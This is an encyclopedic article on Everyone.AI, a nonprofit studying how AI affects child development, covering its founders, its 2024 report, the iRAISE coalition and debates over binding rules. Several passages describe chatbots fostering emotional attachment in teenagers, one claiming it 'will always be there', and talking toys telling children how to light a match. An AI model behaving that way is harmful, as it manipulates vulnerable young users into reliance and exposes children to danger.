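# Everyone.AI: the founding, mission and work of a nonprofit on children and AI

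## The founders, mission and organisation of Everyone.AI

Everyone.AI is a nonprofit that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect the cognitive, emotional and social development of children and young people, and advises governments, companies, parents and teachers on the subject. Grégory Renard, an AI engineer, is president of its board. Mathilde Cerioli, a neuroscientist, is its chief scientist, and Anne-Sophie Seret, who has worked in sales and education technology, is its executive director. The organisation published its first research report in May 2024. In February 2025 it launched an international coalition with the Paris Peace Forum, a French body that brings governments, companies and civil society groups together on global problems. Most public information about Everyone.AI comes from the organisation itself, its partners, or the hosts of events where its staff spoke.

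The technology behind its work is generative AI: software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train a model on a very large collection of examples until it can reproduce the patterns in them, and the model then composes new material along the same lines. Children had met AI long before this, mostly without noticing. Streaming services and social media use it to choose what to show next, and video games use it to adjust their difficulty to the player. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty (2024), in *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era*, the organisation's first report, put the turning point at November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and members of the public could hold a conversation with such a system directly. (Cerioli signed the report under her longer surname.)

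### The founders and staff

Cerioli's role as a founder is the best documented. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) speaker profile *Mathilde Cerioli* lists her as chief scientist and co-founder, and the moderator of a Paris panel introduced her the same way in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). She has a master's degree in psychology and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from the Université de Montréal. In Pixel Parenting's podcast episode *Why Kids Bond With an AI Companion, and How to Approach It* (2026), she said that she had worked as a clinician in child neuropsychology and had studied how video games and board games might improve children's cognitive functioning in her doctoral research. She then moved her research to generative AI, which she saw as a "huge paradigm shift" in children's surroundings because it changed both the tools they use and the habits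 of the people around them.

The evidence that Seret co-founded Everyone.AI is thinner. The Org's *Anne-Sophie Seret*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists her as executive director and co-founder, and as the founder of Fly Little Dragon, a company in early childhood education and positive parenting. A somewhat better source is French Morning's *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era*, which announced a talk where "the French co-founders" of Everyone.AI would present the 2024 report. The three speakers listed were Cerioli, Seret and Céline Malvoisin, a speech therapist who is the organisation's chief learning officer. The announcement uses "co-founders" for the group rather than for each speaker by name, so it supports Seret's claim without quite proving it, and it suggests that Malvoisin may also be a founder.

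Renard was not on that bill. Both the 2024 report and *everyone.AI INC*, the organisation's profile on the charitable giving platform Benevity, list him as board president. No source found so far calls him a co-founder. According to his entry in the report's list of experts, he has more than twenty years of experience in natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language, and in "frugal AI", which aims to use less computing power and data. The entry also says that he received a 2022 AI award from a research programme linked to NASA and the SETI Institute, and that he helped start an initiative called AI4Humanity in France. He was thus both Everyone.AI's board president and one of the AI experts it consulted for the report, its first, which he also reviewed before publication.

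The staff appears to be small. In 2024, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty wrote that they had limited their recommendations to what "a small team of experts" could support. TLC Lab, a research group, has since identified its member Nandini Asavari Bharadwaj as a part-time researcher at Everyone.AI. Cerioli is also chief scientist of the coalition, now called iRAISE. Seret is its chief program officer, according to WISE's conference profile *Anne-Sophie Seret*.

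### Date, legal form and money

Everyone.AI was at work by May 2024, the date of the report, but how much earlier it began is less clear. At the Paris panel in June 2026, Cerioli recalled "early conversations with experts" from two and a half years before, which would put them around the end of 2023. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, said at the same panel that she met the team in San Francisco soon after she joined the French government in September 2024. She described a group of French people, "so lonely in the middle of SF", pressing an issue that hardly anyone around them had taken up. Chappaz is a sympathetic source, because French diplomats have helped to recruit for the coalition, but her account is consistent with the other evidence. The French consulate in San Francisco supported the 2024 report, and its science attachée was one of the reviewers.

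The country of registration is unclear. The registered name, everyone.AI INC, suggests an American corporation, but the OECD places the organisation in France. No known public filing gives its date and place of incorporation, tax status or income, and neither does its Benevity profile.

Benevity lists Everyone.AI for donations, and French Morning announced a free talk at which donations were welcome, but neither source gives an amount. The missing accounts matter more than they would for a charity that only ran school workshops, because Everyone.AI offers help to companies that make AI products. By 2026, Cerioli was also describing a tool that her team and its partners use to rate how AI models behave towards young users. The public record does not show whether the companies pay for any of this work, which would matter to anyone weighing those ratings.

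### What the mission means

In its Benevity profile, Everyone.AI says its mission is to "anticipate and educate". It wants to foresee how AI could help or harm children as they develop, and to teach others about both. It defines children as people from birth to 25, reasoning that the brain is still maturing until about then, whereas most laws set the limit at 18.

Cerioli describes anticipation as reasoning from what researchers already know about children before anyone has good data on children and AI. Her example at the OpenAI event was emotional reliance on chatbots. Two years earlier, she said, surveys asked parents and teachers about cheating on homework but not about companionship; now at least one teenager in two turns to AI for company or personal questions once in a while. She said the experts she had spoken to early on expected this because they knew how adolescents form attachments,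 even though they had no direct evidence about AI. Recollections of correct forecasts can be unreliable, but Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty did warn in writing in 2024 that people could form deep emotional attachments to AI agents, and that children were particularly at risk because they are quicker to see machines as human. They did not estimate how common this would become or how much harm it would do, which made their forecast easier to get right.

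The profile on the OECD's site adds a third verb to the mission, "assessing". That matches the later turn towards testing AI models.

Two terms recur throughout the organisation's publications. The first, cognitive development, is the growth of attention, memory, reasoning and self-control from infancy to adulthood. One small part of it is an ability psychologists call dual representation. To learn about dogs from a flashcard, for example, a toddler has to understand both that the card is an object to hold or chew and that it stands for an animal that is not in the room. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, drawing on the work of the psychologist Judy DeLoache, write that children acquire this ability gradually between the ages of three and five. Younger children often pay more attention to a screen itself than to what it shows. This is partly why babies and toddlers seldom learn much from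 video, and why an app that responds to touch does not necessarily teach them more.

Socio-emotional development is how children learn to handle emotions and form relationships. Part of it is theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking or feeling. Cerioli illustrated this on Pixel Parenting with her own conversation with the host, in which she kept talking because the host looked approving. Children do much of this learning between about four and eight, when they also play with the new talking toys that run on generative AI. A child has to learn to deal with a friend who wants a turn and objects to rough handling, whereas the toy can be shaken and changes the subject on demand. Cerioli objects that a child cannot learn theory of mind from a toy, because the toy has no mind.

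This argument is incomplete, because children also practise on dolls and story characters, which have no minds either, and nobody thinks this stunts them. The worry is strongest where a talking toy takes up time a child would otherwise spend with other children, or teaches the child to expect company that never disagrees. Cerioli thinks the toys could have interesting uses, but advises "extreme caution" for now because so little research exists.

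She argues from these examples that children should be treated separately. An adult who hands a task to AI usually has the skill already, but a child may be at the age for learning it, so a tool that does too much can replace the child's practice. No statement by Renard on why children need separate attention has been found.

### Three audiences

Everyone.AI groups its work by audience. In its Benevity profile, it lists regulators and institutions first and offers them advice on guidelines and rules for AI that involves children. Talking toys are one area where it sees a gap. Cerioli said in June 2026 that a toy could be sold as long as a child could not choke on it, that no standard covered what it might say, and that some toys had told children how to light a match. The clearest sign that a government wanted this advice is a later report on generative AI and child development, which Cerioli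 wrote with a co-author from another organisation. TLC Lab, which contributed to the report, says it was written in response to a call for scientific input from the French presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies.

The organisation offers to help companies adapt and develop products so that they serve children's well-being. Much of this work concerns how a chatbot phrases its replies. Cerioli gave Pixel Parenting two example replies to a teenager who has had a bad day with a friend. One says that the situation sounds difficult and lists two things that might help. The other gives the same advice but opens like a girlfriend who has been through it all herself, which invites the teenager to treat the software as a confidante.

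She does not think that developers set out to produce the second kind. Models learn from human writing, which is full of human relationships. Developers then refine them by asking people which of several answers they prefer, and people tend to pick the warmer one. On this account, a company that wants a less intimate product for the young has to train against its own raters' preferences. This is a real drawback, and it helps explain why firms might need outside pressure as well as advice. It is unclear whether Everyone.AI's advice has changed any particular product. Its project description for the Paris Peace Forum's *Beneficial AI for Children* (2025) refers to partnerships with "leading tech companies" but names none of them. French Morning describes Cerioli as a consultant to "top EdTech and gaming companies", again without names.

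Everyone.AI's third audience is parents and educators, and it aims to equip them to guide children safely. In public, Cerioli suggests that parents ask what a child uses AI for and where it has made things easier, since the answer may reveal what the child is missing elsewhere. She is not very worried about a teenager who asks a chatbot for three ways to resolve a quarrel and then tries one, but she does worry about one who runs every text message to a friend through ChatGPT or Gemini before replying, because the habit gives a false sense of safety.

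### Courses and conferences

According to the Benevity profile, the training courses cover phones, social media, video games and generative AI, including risks such as addiction and the opportunities these tools offer. This breadth makes some sense for an organisation focused on AI, because algorithms select much of what teenagers see on their phones. But the profile gives no syllabus, dates, prices or attendance figures, and no independent account of a course has been found, so the only evidence that the courses exist is the organisation's own statement.

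The conferences are easier to confirm. Everyone.AI describes them as occasions to think about the ethics of AI and its desirable and undesirable uses. A French podcast for parents broadcast one, recorded in Paris during the AI Action Summit of February 2025, as Génération Parents' *Intelligence artificielle*. The speakers, Cerioli and Seret, discussed AI in education, why children become attached to machines, and sensible habits of use.

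e-Enfance, a French child-protection association, also advertised an evening conference in Paris on AI and young people's brains for 12 February 2025, the day after the summit closed, apparently with registration through Everyone.AI's website. This may well be the event on the podcast. If it was a separate one, the advertisement shows only that somebody planned it, and the same goes for the talk that French Morning announced.

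Other organisations host much of the rest of Everyone.AI's public activity. Cerioli appeared on an OpenAI panel in June 2026, which has a public transcript, with Chappaz, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane and an OECD policy analyst. Renard is less visible in public, but the Paris Peace Forum (2025) listed him and Cerioli among the new coalition's experts when it announced the coalition's launch.

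## The 2024 report on child development and AI

Everyone.AI bases much of its advice on its first report. In its project description for the Paris Peace Forum, the organisation says the report enabled it to create guidelines and teaching resources for advising companies and policymakers. For the report, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty drew on interviews with specialists and on published research about how children develop and use technology.

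### Interviews and reading

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty give the number of specialists they interviewed as 15 in the abstract and 16 in the main text, but the appendix lists only 14. Nine of the 14 worked in AI, technology or product development, including Renard and Louis Monier, founder of the early search engine AltaVista. The appendix lists the other five as child development experts, though only one as a professor, at Pacific University in Oregon. Another was a senior director at Sesame Workshop, which produces *Sesame Street*, and a third led product design at Udemy, which sells online courses. Everyone.AI has said its child development specialists come from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Harvard, but the appendix doesn't list any of the five as working at those three.

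The interviews lasted 105.4 minutes on average and 14 hours and 3 minutes in total, which means there were about eight. Either the authors interviewed several people at once or the timings leave some of them out. The experts volunteered their time, and the authors acknowledge that they did not select them at random. The authors asked the experts about future trends in AI and how these might affect children in the short and long term, but published neither the questions nor the individual answers.

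The report uses interviews with AI experts to describe coming developments in AI, and existing research and interviews about child development to work out how those developments might affect children. It is not a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by fixed rules so that others can check whether they left out inconvenient studies. Nine of the 14 listed experts also reviewed the draft, so most of the reviewers had contributed their views to it.

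### Hopes and fears by age

The AI experts expected AI to become pervasive in children's lives. In leisure, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty foresaw game characters capable of richer conversation, more absorbing feeds and wider use of virtual reality. In education, they expected AI to provide personal tutoring to children who had never had it and to help teachers prepare lessons. They also thought that voice assistants, chatbots and robots would merge into agents that could talk, recognise images and adapt to their user. Mattel had cancelled a similar product, Aristotle, in 2017 before its release, after parents and child development experts objected to the voice assistant, which was meant to be used from infancy as a child grew up. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty still expected home assistants with similar abilities to arrive.

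The report seldom separates what the child development experts said from what came from reading, so its hopes and fears for each age mix the two. For children under three, the main fear was that apps would replace conversation, touch and play with objects, and the hopes were modest. In one experiment, two-year-olds copied a robot only if it had made eye contact with them first, which suggests that a robot might teach them better than a voice from a speaker.

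The authors were more hopeful about children aged three to six, who ask many questions but usually cannot read or type, because a talking agent could answer their questions. But children under about five also ask a voice assistant where they left their things, because they do not understand that it doesn't have that information.

For schoolchildren, they hoped for lessons pitched at the right level, with immediate feedback. They feared that points and badges would teach pupils to work for the reward and lose interest in the subject. They also worried about virtual reality. In one study, primary-school children watched a digital double of themselves swimming with orcas and later believed they had really done it.

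Teenagers face a different problem, because the brain's reward system matures before the systems for self-control, so a feed that gets better at offering rewards is especially hard for them to stop using. But social media can also be a vital source of support for gay or transgender teenagers who cannot talk to their families.

### From a talking robot to weaker social skills

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty warn that conversational agents could weaken children's empathy. When a robot answers in a natural voice, a child is more likely to see it as human, and people who see a machine that way tend to feel more attached to it. A child who then spends more time with the robot may spend less time with parents and friends. Because the robot cannot fully convey human emotion or return the child's affection, the child gets less practice at reading social cues and responding to other people's feelings.

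The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this argument. Researchers have observed children treating machines as human and forming bonds with voice assistants, although most of the attachment research in the report concerns adults. The claim that children lose time with people is an assumption taken from research on screens. If the robot replaces an hour of television, the child may lose no time with people. The final step is based on studies showing how much infants gain from responsive parents, which cannot show what a ten-year-old loses by talking to a chatbot.

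Some of the report's own sources suggest benefits. In a small pilot study, voice assistants encouraged helpful behaviour and good social play among three- and four-year-olds, though the assistants also distracted the children. Robots have improved some social skills in autistic children. The report's authors knew of no randomised trial with non-autistic children, so in 2024 it was unclear whether the overall effect was harmful, helpful or negligible.

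### Recommendations

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty made 18 short-term recommendations and sorted them by audience. They asked governments and international agencies to:

- work out what a child's right to development means in a world with AI;
- adapt the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act to children, since a product with little risk for adults may be riskier for them;
- have experts from several fields decide which uses of AI agents suit which ages;
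- extend guidelines on collecting minors' data from age 13 to 15;
- test digital products for the young as strictly as physical ones;
- promote fair access to good AI products.

They asked the people who make products to:

- switch on parental controls by default;
- filter content by age;
- change the design as the child grows;
- keep addictive features to a minimum;
- run randomised trials to back any claim that a product works;
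- judge educational products by learning, and stop judging them by time spent;
- commit to professional ethics, much as doctors do;
- make ethics and knowledge of human development part of the training developers need to graduate;
- let users control what they see and refuse AI agents or monitoring.

The last group of recommendations is for institutions, governments and schools to support parents and teachers with AI training for teachers, courses on what humans and AI can each do, and age ratings like those for films.

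The report also sets out four longer-term aims: an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change, more research, regulation, and education for everyone involved.

The call for randomised trials is probably the most valuable recommendation, because they would supply evidence that the report lacks. Some other recommendations are vague about who would carry them out. For instance, the training requirement is addressed to product makers, but universities would have to adopt it. The report also calls for developers to behave ethically "rather than relying on regulators", which fits poorly with its requests for stricter rules.

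### What the claims rest on

The report draws on expert opinion, studies of children, and research on adults and on older technology. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a study of children, so the table sorts some of the report's main claims by the support Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty give for them.

| Claim | Support in the report |
|---|---|
| AI will spread through children's leisure, schooling and homes | Expert forecasts and earlier trends in technology use |
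| Television characters that converse through AI can help children learn | Studies of children using such programmes |
| Children over five may trust machines too much | Experiments with children, and studies of adults |
| Early screen use can hold back later learning | Studies that followed children over time, mostly before generative AI |
| Virtual reality can change behaviour and self-image | Mostly studies of adults, with a few of children |
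| AI companions could weaken social skills | Inference from research on attachment, parenting and screens |

Even the studies of children need careful interpretation. In one, each extra hour of television at age two was associated with a 7% drop in classroom engagement and a 6% drop in maths proficiency by fourth grade, at about age ten. Families whose toddlers watch a lot of television may differ from others in many ways, so the television may not be the cause. Television also can't respond to a child, which is the main difference between it and generative AI.

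At least one citation doesn't closely match the claim it supports. The report states that preschool children copy even irrelevant actions by humanoid robots, but the study it cites, judging by its title, is about children giving in to peer pressure from a group of robots. That is a different effect, though also a reason for caution with robots.

### The figure of 25 years

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty write that the brain reaches full maturity "only around the age of 25", but they cite no study for this claim, on which Everyone.AI's age range of 0 to 25 depends.

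Development does continue after 18. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*, a research review, describes brain scans that show changes continuing into young adulthood. An end point of 25 is much harder to justify. According to The News International's *When do we really become adults?* (2026), the number was extrapolated from early studies that stopped tracking people at around 20. A McGill University article likewise attributes it to general trends rather than a single definitive study.

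Large studies give different ages depending on what they measure. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 3,802 people, from newborns to 90-year-olds, to look for ages at which the brain's network of connections starts to develop in a new direction. It found four, at about 9, 32, 66 and 83. By that measure, the phase that begins in late childhood lasts until about 32, with no turning point at 25. But the researchers also note that the passage to adulthood depends on culture and history as well as biology.

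Tests of ability give a younger age for maturity than the scans do. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 to study executive function, the skills people use to hold information in mind, plan and resist impulses. These skills improved fastest between ages 10 and 15 and levelled off at adult performance between 18 and 20. This result is more directly relevant to Everyone.AI's work than the scans are, because the nonprofit wants to protect abilities such as attention, memory and self-control.

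People may still use those skills less well when friends are watching. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* summarises research in which reasoning reached adult levels by 16, while self-control and resistance to peer influence kept maturing into the twenties. The psychologist B.J. Casey, whose work on the teenage reward system the 2024 report cites, put full maturity at around 22, according to Inside Science.

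Some newer evidence supports the mid-twenties. *Tu cerebro madura hasta los 24 años (y no antes)* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reported on an atlas of 1.3 million brain cells that places a turning point in maturation at 24. Results vary partly because scientists disagree about which properties make a brain mature, as *Searching for Signatures of Brain Maturity* explains.

So it is defensible to say that the brain is still changing until roughly 25, but that does not show that a 24-year-old is vulnerable to a chatbot in the way a 14-year-old may be. The report offers little evidence on this. When Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty discuss virtual reality, they even treat experiments on young adults as evidence about adults, then ask how children might be affected. Their recommendations to governments concern people under 18, and almost nothing in the report depends on the figure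 of 25.

### The forecasts two years on

The forecast that AI use would spread among children has held up well. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty cited a survey in which two-thirds of adolescents said they had used generative AI in 2023. In 2026, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, reported that nine in ten tweens and teens were using AI, about a quarter of them daily. The surveys covered different groups, so the figures give only a rough idea of the increase.

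The 2024 report had also raised the concern that children would take personal problems to AI. Common Sense Media found that 37% of tweens and teens had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems. One in five of those who used AI said it would be hard to go a month without it. That suggests some reliance, although many people would say the same of a search engine. These figures don't show whether the conversations did harm.

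Talking products for very young children have also returned. *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact* (2025), an article from the American think tank Brookings, reported that companies including OpenAI and xAI were working to bring AI toys for infants and children to market. According to the article, it was not yet clear how generative AI would affect children's cognitive and socio-emotional development. More than a year after the 2024 report, its forecast about social skills had still not been tested.

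## The iRAISE coalition of governments, companies and researchers

Most of Everyone.AI's 2024 recommendations were addressed to governments and companies, so it could not carry them out itself. The Paris Peace Forum has been its main partner in reaching both groups. Since 2018 the Forum has tried to broker agreements on cross-border problems such as cybersecurity and critical minerals, and it began working on AI in 2021. On 10 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the Forum announced an international coalition on children and AI that the two organizations would lead together. France's minister for international partnerships supported the project.

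The founders first called it the Beneficial AI for Children coalition. They have since renamed it *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)*, which is also the title of its founding text on the Paris Peace Forum's website.

The 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, gave Everyone.AI more credit than the Forum did. The Forum's headline named only the Forum, while the charity's *5Rights joins global call to make AI safe for children* attributes the founding text to Everyone.AI. 5Rights signed that text, so its confirmation of the launch is not independent.

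### The Call to Action

The founding text is known as the Call to Action. Its premise is that other groups already work on online safety, privacy and digital literacy, while few look at how AI affects the way children develop. One of the dangers it lists is the parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment to a figure that cannot return it. Members endorse seven principles:

- child safety, including protection from harmful content, exploitation and abuse;
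- the best interests of the child, with human oversight of AI systems;
- ethical, equitable and inclusive AI that works for children of every background and ability;
- age-appropriate AI by design;
- fair and transparent AI, explained in terms that children and their guardians can follow;
- family-inclusive design, which gives carers practical tools and takes children's own views into account;
- privacy for children, with as little collection of personal data as possible.

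"Age-appropriate by design" means that developers fit a product to a child's stage of development from the start, instead of adding a filter to an adult product later. At the OpenAI panel in June 2026, Cerioli compared AI with films, saying she would watch *Jurassic Park* with a 13-year-old but not with a three-year-old. With AI, she said, developers also have to consider how the software behaves. A tutoring program should ask a child which part of the lesson was confusing, but similar probing may be wrong when a child is in distress.

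The principle is rather coarse, mentioning early childhood, adolescents and older teens but not the primary-school years. Cerioli now recommends at least four age bands, with divisions at 3, 6, 13 and 18.

The privacy principle limits the use of children's data to what is necessary for several purposes, including improving the product. A company could read that as permission to refine a chatbot using children's conversations.

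The five objectives describe what the coalition will do. Members are to:

- agree on shared guidelines for judging AI products and reducing their risks;
- use scientific evidence to assess products, and encourage long-term studies;
- build a network of experts who can give continuing advice;
- help different disciplines, industries and countries to work together;
- promote AI education for teachers, parents and children.

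None of the objectives has a deadline or a measure of success.

### Who joined

The companies named at the launch were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Plug and Play, Vivendi and EvidenceB. The first three make some of the most widely used chatbots, and Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. Microsoft has since joined, according to iRAISE's website.

None of the published lists includes Meta or Snap, a significant gap given how many young people use their chatbots. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a report issued through the coalition, cites a survey finding that one in five American teenagers uses Meta AI. Snapchat's My AI is among the three chatbots that British children use most. The lists also omit Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters.

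Nine governments were on the first list: France, Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico, Senegal and Togo. The website now lists twelve, including Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Uruguay. France is the only G7 member among them. The United States, which has the most direct power over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they are based there, has not joined.

The child-protection groups include 5Rights, Common Sense Media, e-Enfance and the NSPCC, a British children's charity. Other members specialise in combating online sexual exploitation, such as the WeProtect Global Alliance, or in children's media, such as the Joan Ganz Cooney Center at Sesame Workshop. The UN agencies UNICEF and UNESCO were "closely associated" with the work at the launch, but not members.

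The Forum also named eight experts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is probably the best known. Sonia Livingstone, of the London School of Economics, studies children's lives online. Two of the eight, Renard and Cerioli, came from Everyone.AI. Research bodies that have since appeared on the website include the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and ETH Zurich in Switzerland.

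### Who runs it and what members must do

The Forum and Everyone.AI jointly lead the coalition. Cerioli and Seret hold its scientific and programme posts, and Adrien Abécassis, the Forum's director of policy initiatives, has represented the coalition at international meetings. Neither the Call to Action nor the launch announcement gives a budget, names a funder or explains how members make decisions.

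The Call to Action is not binding, so a company could sign it without changing its chatbot. Members do not have to report on their progress, submit products for testing or give researchers data. The text does not provide for inspections or penalties, and it has no procedure for removing a member that ignores the principles.

Neugnot-Cerioli concedes that principles are "easy to endorse but hard to audit". The coalition is responding by working out what an auditor would measure. In New Delhi, Abécassis also called for a move to auditable metrics, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Such metrics would make checks possible, but somebody would still need the authority to carry them out.

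### How researchers and companies work together

The coalition's work on teenagers and chatbots began with questions from the companies' product and safety teams. They wanted to know how human a chatbot should seem, when it should refuse a request, how often it should remind users that it is a machine, and how it should respond to someone who mentions suicide. Cerioli's team took these questions to experts in child development, mental health and children's rights.

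The iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop, followed in autumn 2025. Company staff, child-safety groups and academics wrote and compared replies that a chatbot might give to a teenager. They agreed on several limits for users under 18, including bans on romantic role-play and on language that discourages a teenager from leaving the conversation. They could not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express. In October, participants from OpenAI, Google, the telecoms company Orange, UNICEF and the French government discussed the approach at the Forum's annual conference. Cerioli has said that a second lab, on independent and critical thinking, would follow in autumn 2026.

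Starting with the companies made it more likely that engineers could use the results, but it also gave the companies influence over what the researchers studied. Participants in the early conversations made adolescents aged 13 and over the first priority, partly because 13 is often the minimum age for using these products unsupervised. They left younger children for later, although Neugnot-Cerioli has urged extreme caution about talking toys. She also acknowledges that youth participation isn't yet built into the method and that too few governments take part for the coalition to claim global coverage.

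Partners in the coalition appeared together on a public panel in June 2026, just before the G7 summit in Evian. Cerioli reminded Chappaz and Lehane that they had both been at the coalition's launch. The moderator asked all three for one concrete improvement they wanted to see within a year, and OpenAI published a transcript that includes their answers.

Lehane wanted a children's AI safety institute, either as a new body or as part of an existing one. Several countries already have AI safety institutes, but he said these had concentrated on catastrophic risks. The company had made the proposal two weeks or so earlier in OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026). He also set out five minimum protections:

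- estimate users' ages, and give anyone who may be under 18 a version designed for teenagers;
- give parents tools to see and manage what their children do;
- show children no targeted advertising;
- remind them regularly that they are talking to AI;
- pass worrying conversations on to family, experts or the police where necessary.

Chappaz wanted every AI tool that children use to have a child mode switched on by default, along with age checks, because a company cannot protect children if it doesn't know who they are. She said French children open their first social media account at eight on average, although the platforms' minimum age is 13. She also asked companies to give scientists data, support their research and evaluate models before children use them. She hoped for a consensus beyond the G7 and thought "a bit of regulation" was necessary.

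Cerioli's answer was the mildest. She hoped that products would keep improving and that parents could eventually trust them. Earlier in the discussion she had asked companies to involve researchers and young people sooner, but she did not call for a law, a deadline or access to specific data. She may have been tactful because she was at an OpenAI event, but her restraint also reflects a researcher's dependence on companies' goodwill.

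She was more critical of how chatbots behave. In one of her examples, a teenager tells a chatbot that it is like a best friend. The chatbot replies that it is an AI and cannot experience friendship as humans do, but adds that it truly enjoys their conversations and will always be there. The second part of the reply undermines the accurate reminder in the first. A company could meet Lehane's fourth minimum and still encourage the attachment that Cerioli worries about.

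### Cooperation or binding rules

The main argument for working with companies is that they control both the data and the design. Lehane told the panel that about 90% of OpenAI's users aged 13 to 18 use its products for learning in a given week. Without the company's data, outside researchers cannot check that figure or find out what else those teenagers discussed. Companies can also change a chatbot faster than a parliament can pass a law, and the change can reach children in countries that have no such law.

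But by March 2026, more than a year after the launch, cooperation had produced little of the data. Neugnot-Cerioli wrote that platform data was still difficult to obtain, which limited independent verification, and that the coalition needed to push for access. Chappaz also asked for access, citing the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their data to researchers. Data access, the main benefit of cooperation, may therefore depend on legislation.

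5Rights made the case for binding rules in July 2026 by coordinating a joint statement as governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* publicised the statement, but the full text, 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), lists only 89 organisations, a couple of which seem to appear twice, and 38 individuals. The organisations include Amnesty International and Save the Children.

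The signatories' central demand was precertification: companies would have to show that a system affecting children was safe and respected their rights before putting it on the market. They wanted independent proof of safety, so a company's word would not be enough. They also called for:

- a ban on manipulative design, including humanlike chatbots, until companies can show that their products are safe;
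- meaningful penalties for companies that break the rules;
- remedies for children and parents when something goes wrong;
- explicit consent, among other safeguards, before companies train AI on children's images, voices or behaviour.

The last demand is much stricter than the privacy principle in the Call to Action.

Leanda Barrington-Leach, executive director of 5Rights, said companies would keep producing unsafe systems as long as the market rewarded "speed, engagement and data extraction". The signatories also thought that governments already knew what to do and lacked only the will to do it. The founders of iRAISE took a different view in 2025, when they set out to develop guidelines and gather evidence.

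Precertification would be hard to design. A rule covering every system that might "affect" children could apply to most general-purpose AI, and a certificate could soon be out of date because companies revise their models every few months. Testers would also have to allow for context, since a warm reply that suits a lesson may be unwise for a lonely teenager late at night. These problems are better reasons to define the scope carefully and test repeatedly than to let companies judge their own products, because companies face the same difficulties and have a financial interest in the result.

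5Rights and Livingstone backed both iRAISE and the July statement, and joining a voluntary scheme is compatible with campaigning for a law. Neither Everyone.AI nor the Paris Peace Forum signed the statement, but this doesn't show that they oppose it. In its 2024 report, Everyone.AI called for digital products for young people to face tests as strict as those for physical products. The coalition's work on measurement could help regulators write such tests.

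### The UN-launched coalition

On 7 July 2026, during the same Geneva meeting, governments and UN agencies launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. It is separate from iRAISE, though the two share a subject and some backers.

| | iRAISE | UN-launched coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Paris, February 2025 | Geneva, July 2026 |
| Leaders | Paris Peace Forum and Everyone.AI | France, Spain and UNICEF |
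| Governments | 12 | 18, by the French count |
| Companies | Take part directly | None on the published member list |
| Everyone.AI's role | Co-leader | None mentioned at the launch |

UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 17 countries and the European Union as supporters of the new coalition, while the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 countries and adds that Kenya chaired the launch with France and Spain. France, Bulgaria and Luxembourg belong to both this coalition and iRAISE. Canada, Italy and Japan, all G7 members, joined only the new one.

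The coalition's members promised to share evidence, develop practical guidance and coordinate governments, industry and civil society. They also promised to involve children in the design and oversight of AI. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) described this involvement as a legal obligation, which comes from children's existing right to be heard. The launch announcements contain no new duties for companies.

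### The Charter and OpenAI's money

Companies made their commitments four months later. On 10 November 2026, during the Paris Peace Forum's annual conference, the French presidency published a charter under the new coalition's name. The *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026), or Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children, combines shared principles with a programme of independent research. Its annexes cover how to organise the programme, evaluate AI and publish the results.

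President Emmanuel Macron had raised expectations beforehand. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reported that he wanted a ban on AI that puts children at risk. According to Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026), he also announced that companies would accept the principle of "pre-certification", which 5Rights and its allies had demanded. The newspaper then reported that the Charter did not mention certification and that companies would do the testing themselves "where relevant". AI produces the entire newspaper, so its reading of the Charter is weak evidence. If that reading is right, the signatories settled the dispute over testing in the companies' favour, at least for now.

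States may have signed a text other than the Charter. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), published the same day, reported that the United Arab Emirates had joined a French declaration, but did not make clear how that declaration related to the Charter.

OpenAI signed the Charter and pledged $2 million to the UN-launched coalition's scientific research network. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the company said the money would help researchers develop shared tools for measuring the risks and benefits of AI for children. It also said that, under the Charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions and findings will be published even when they are negative or inconclusive.

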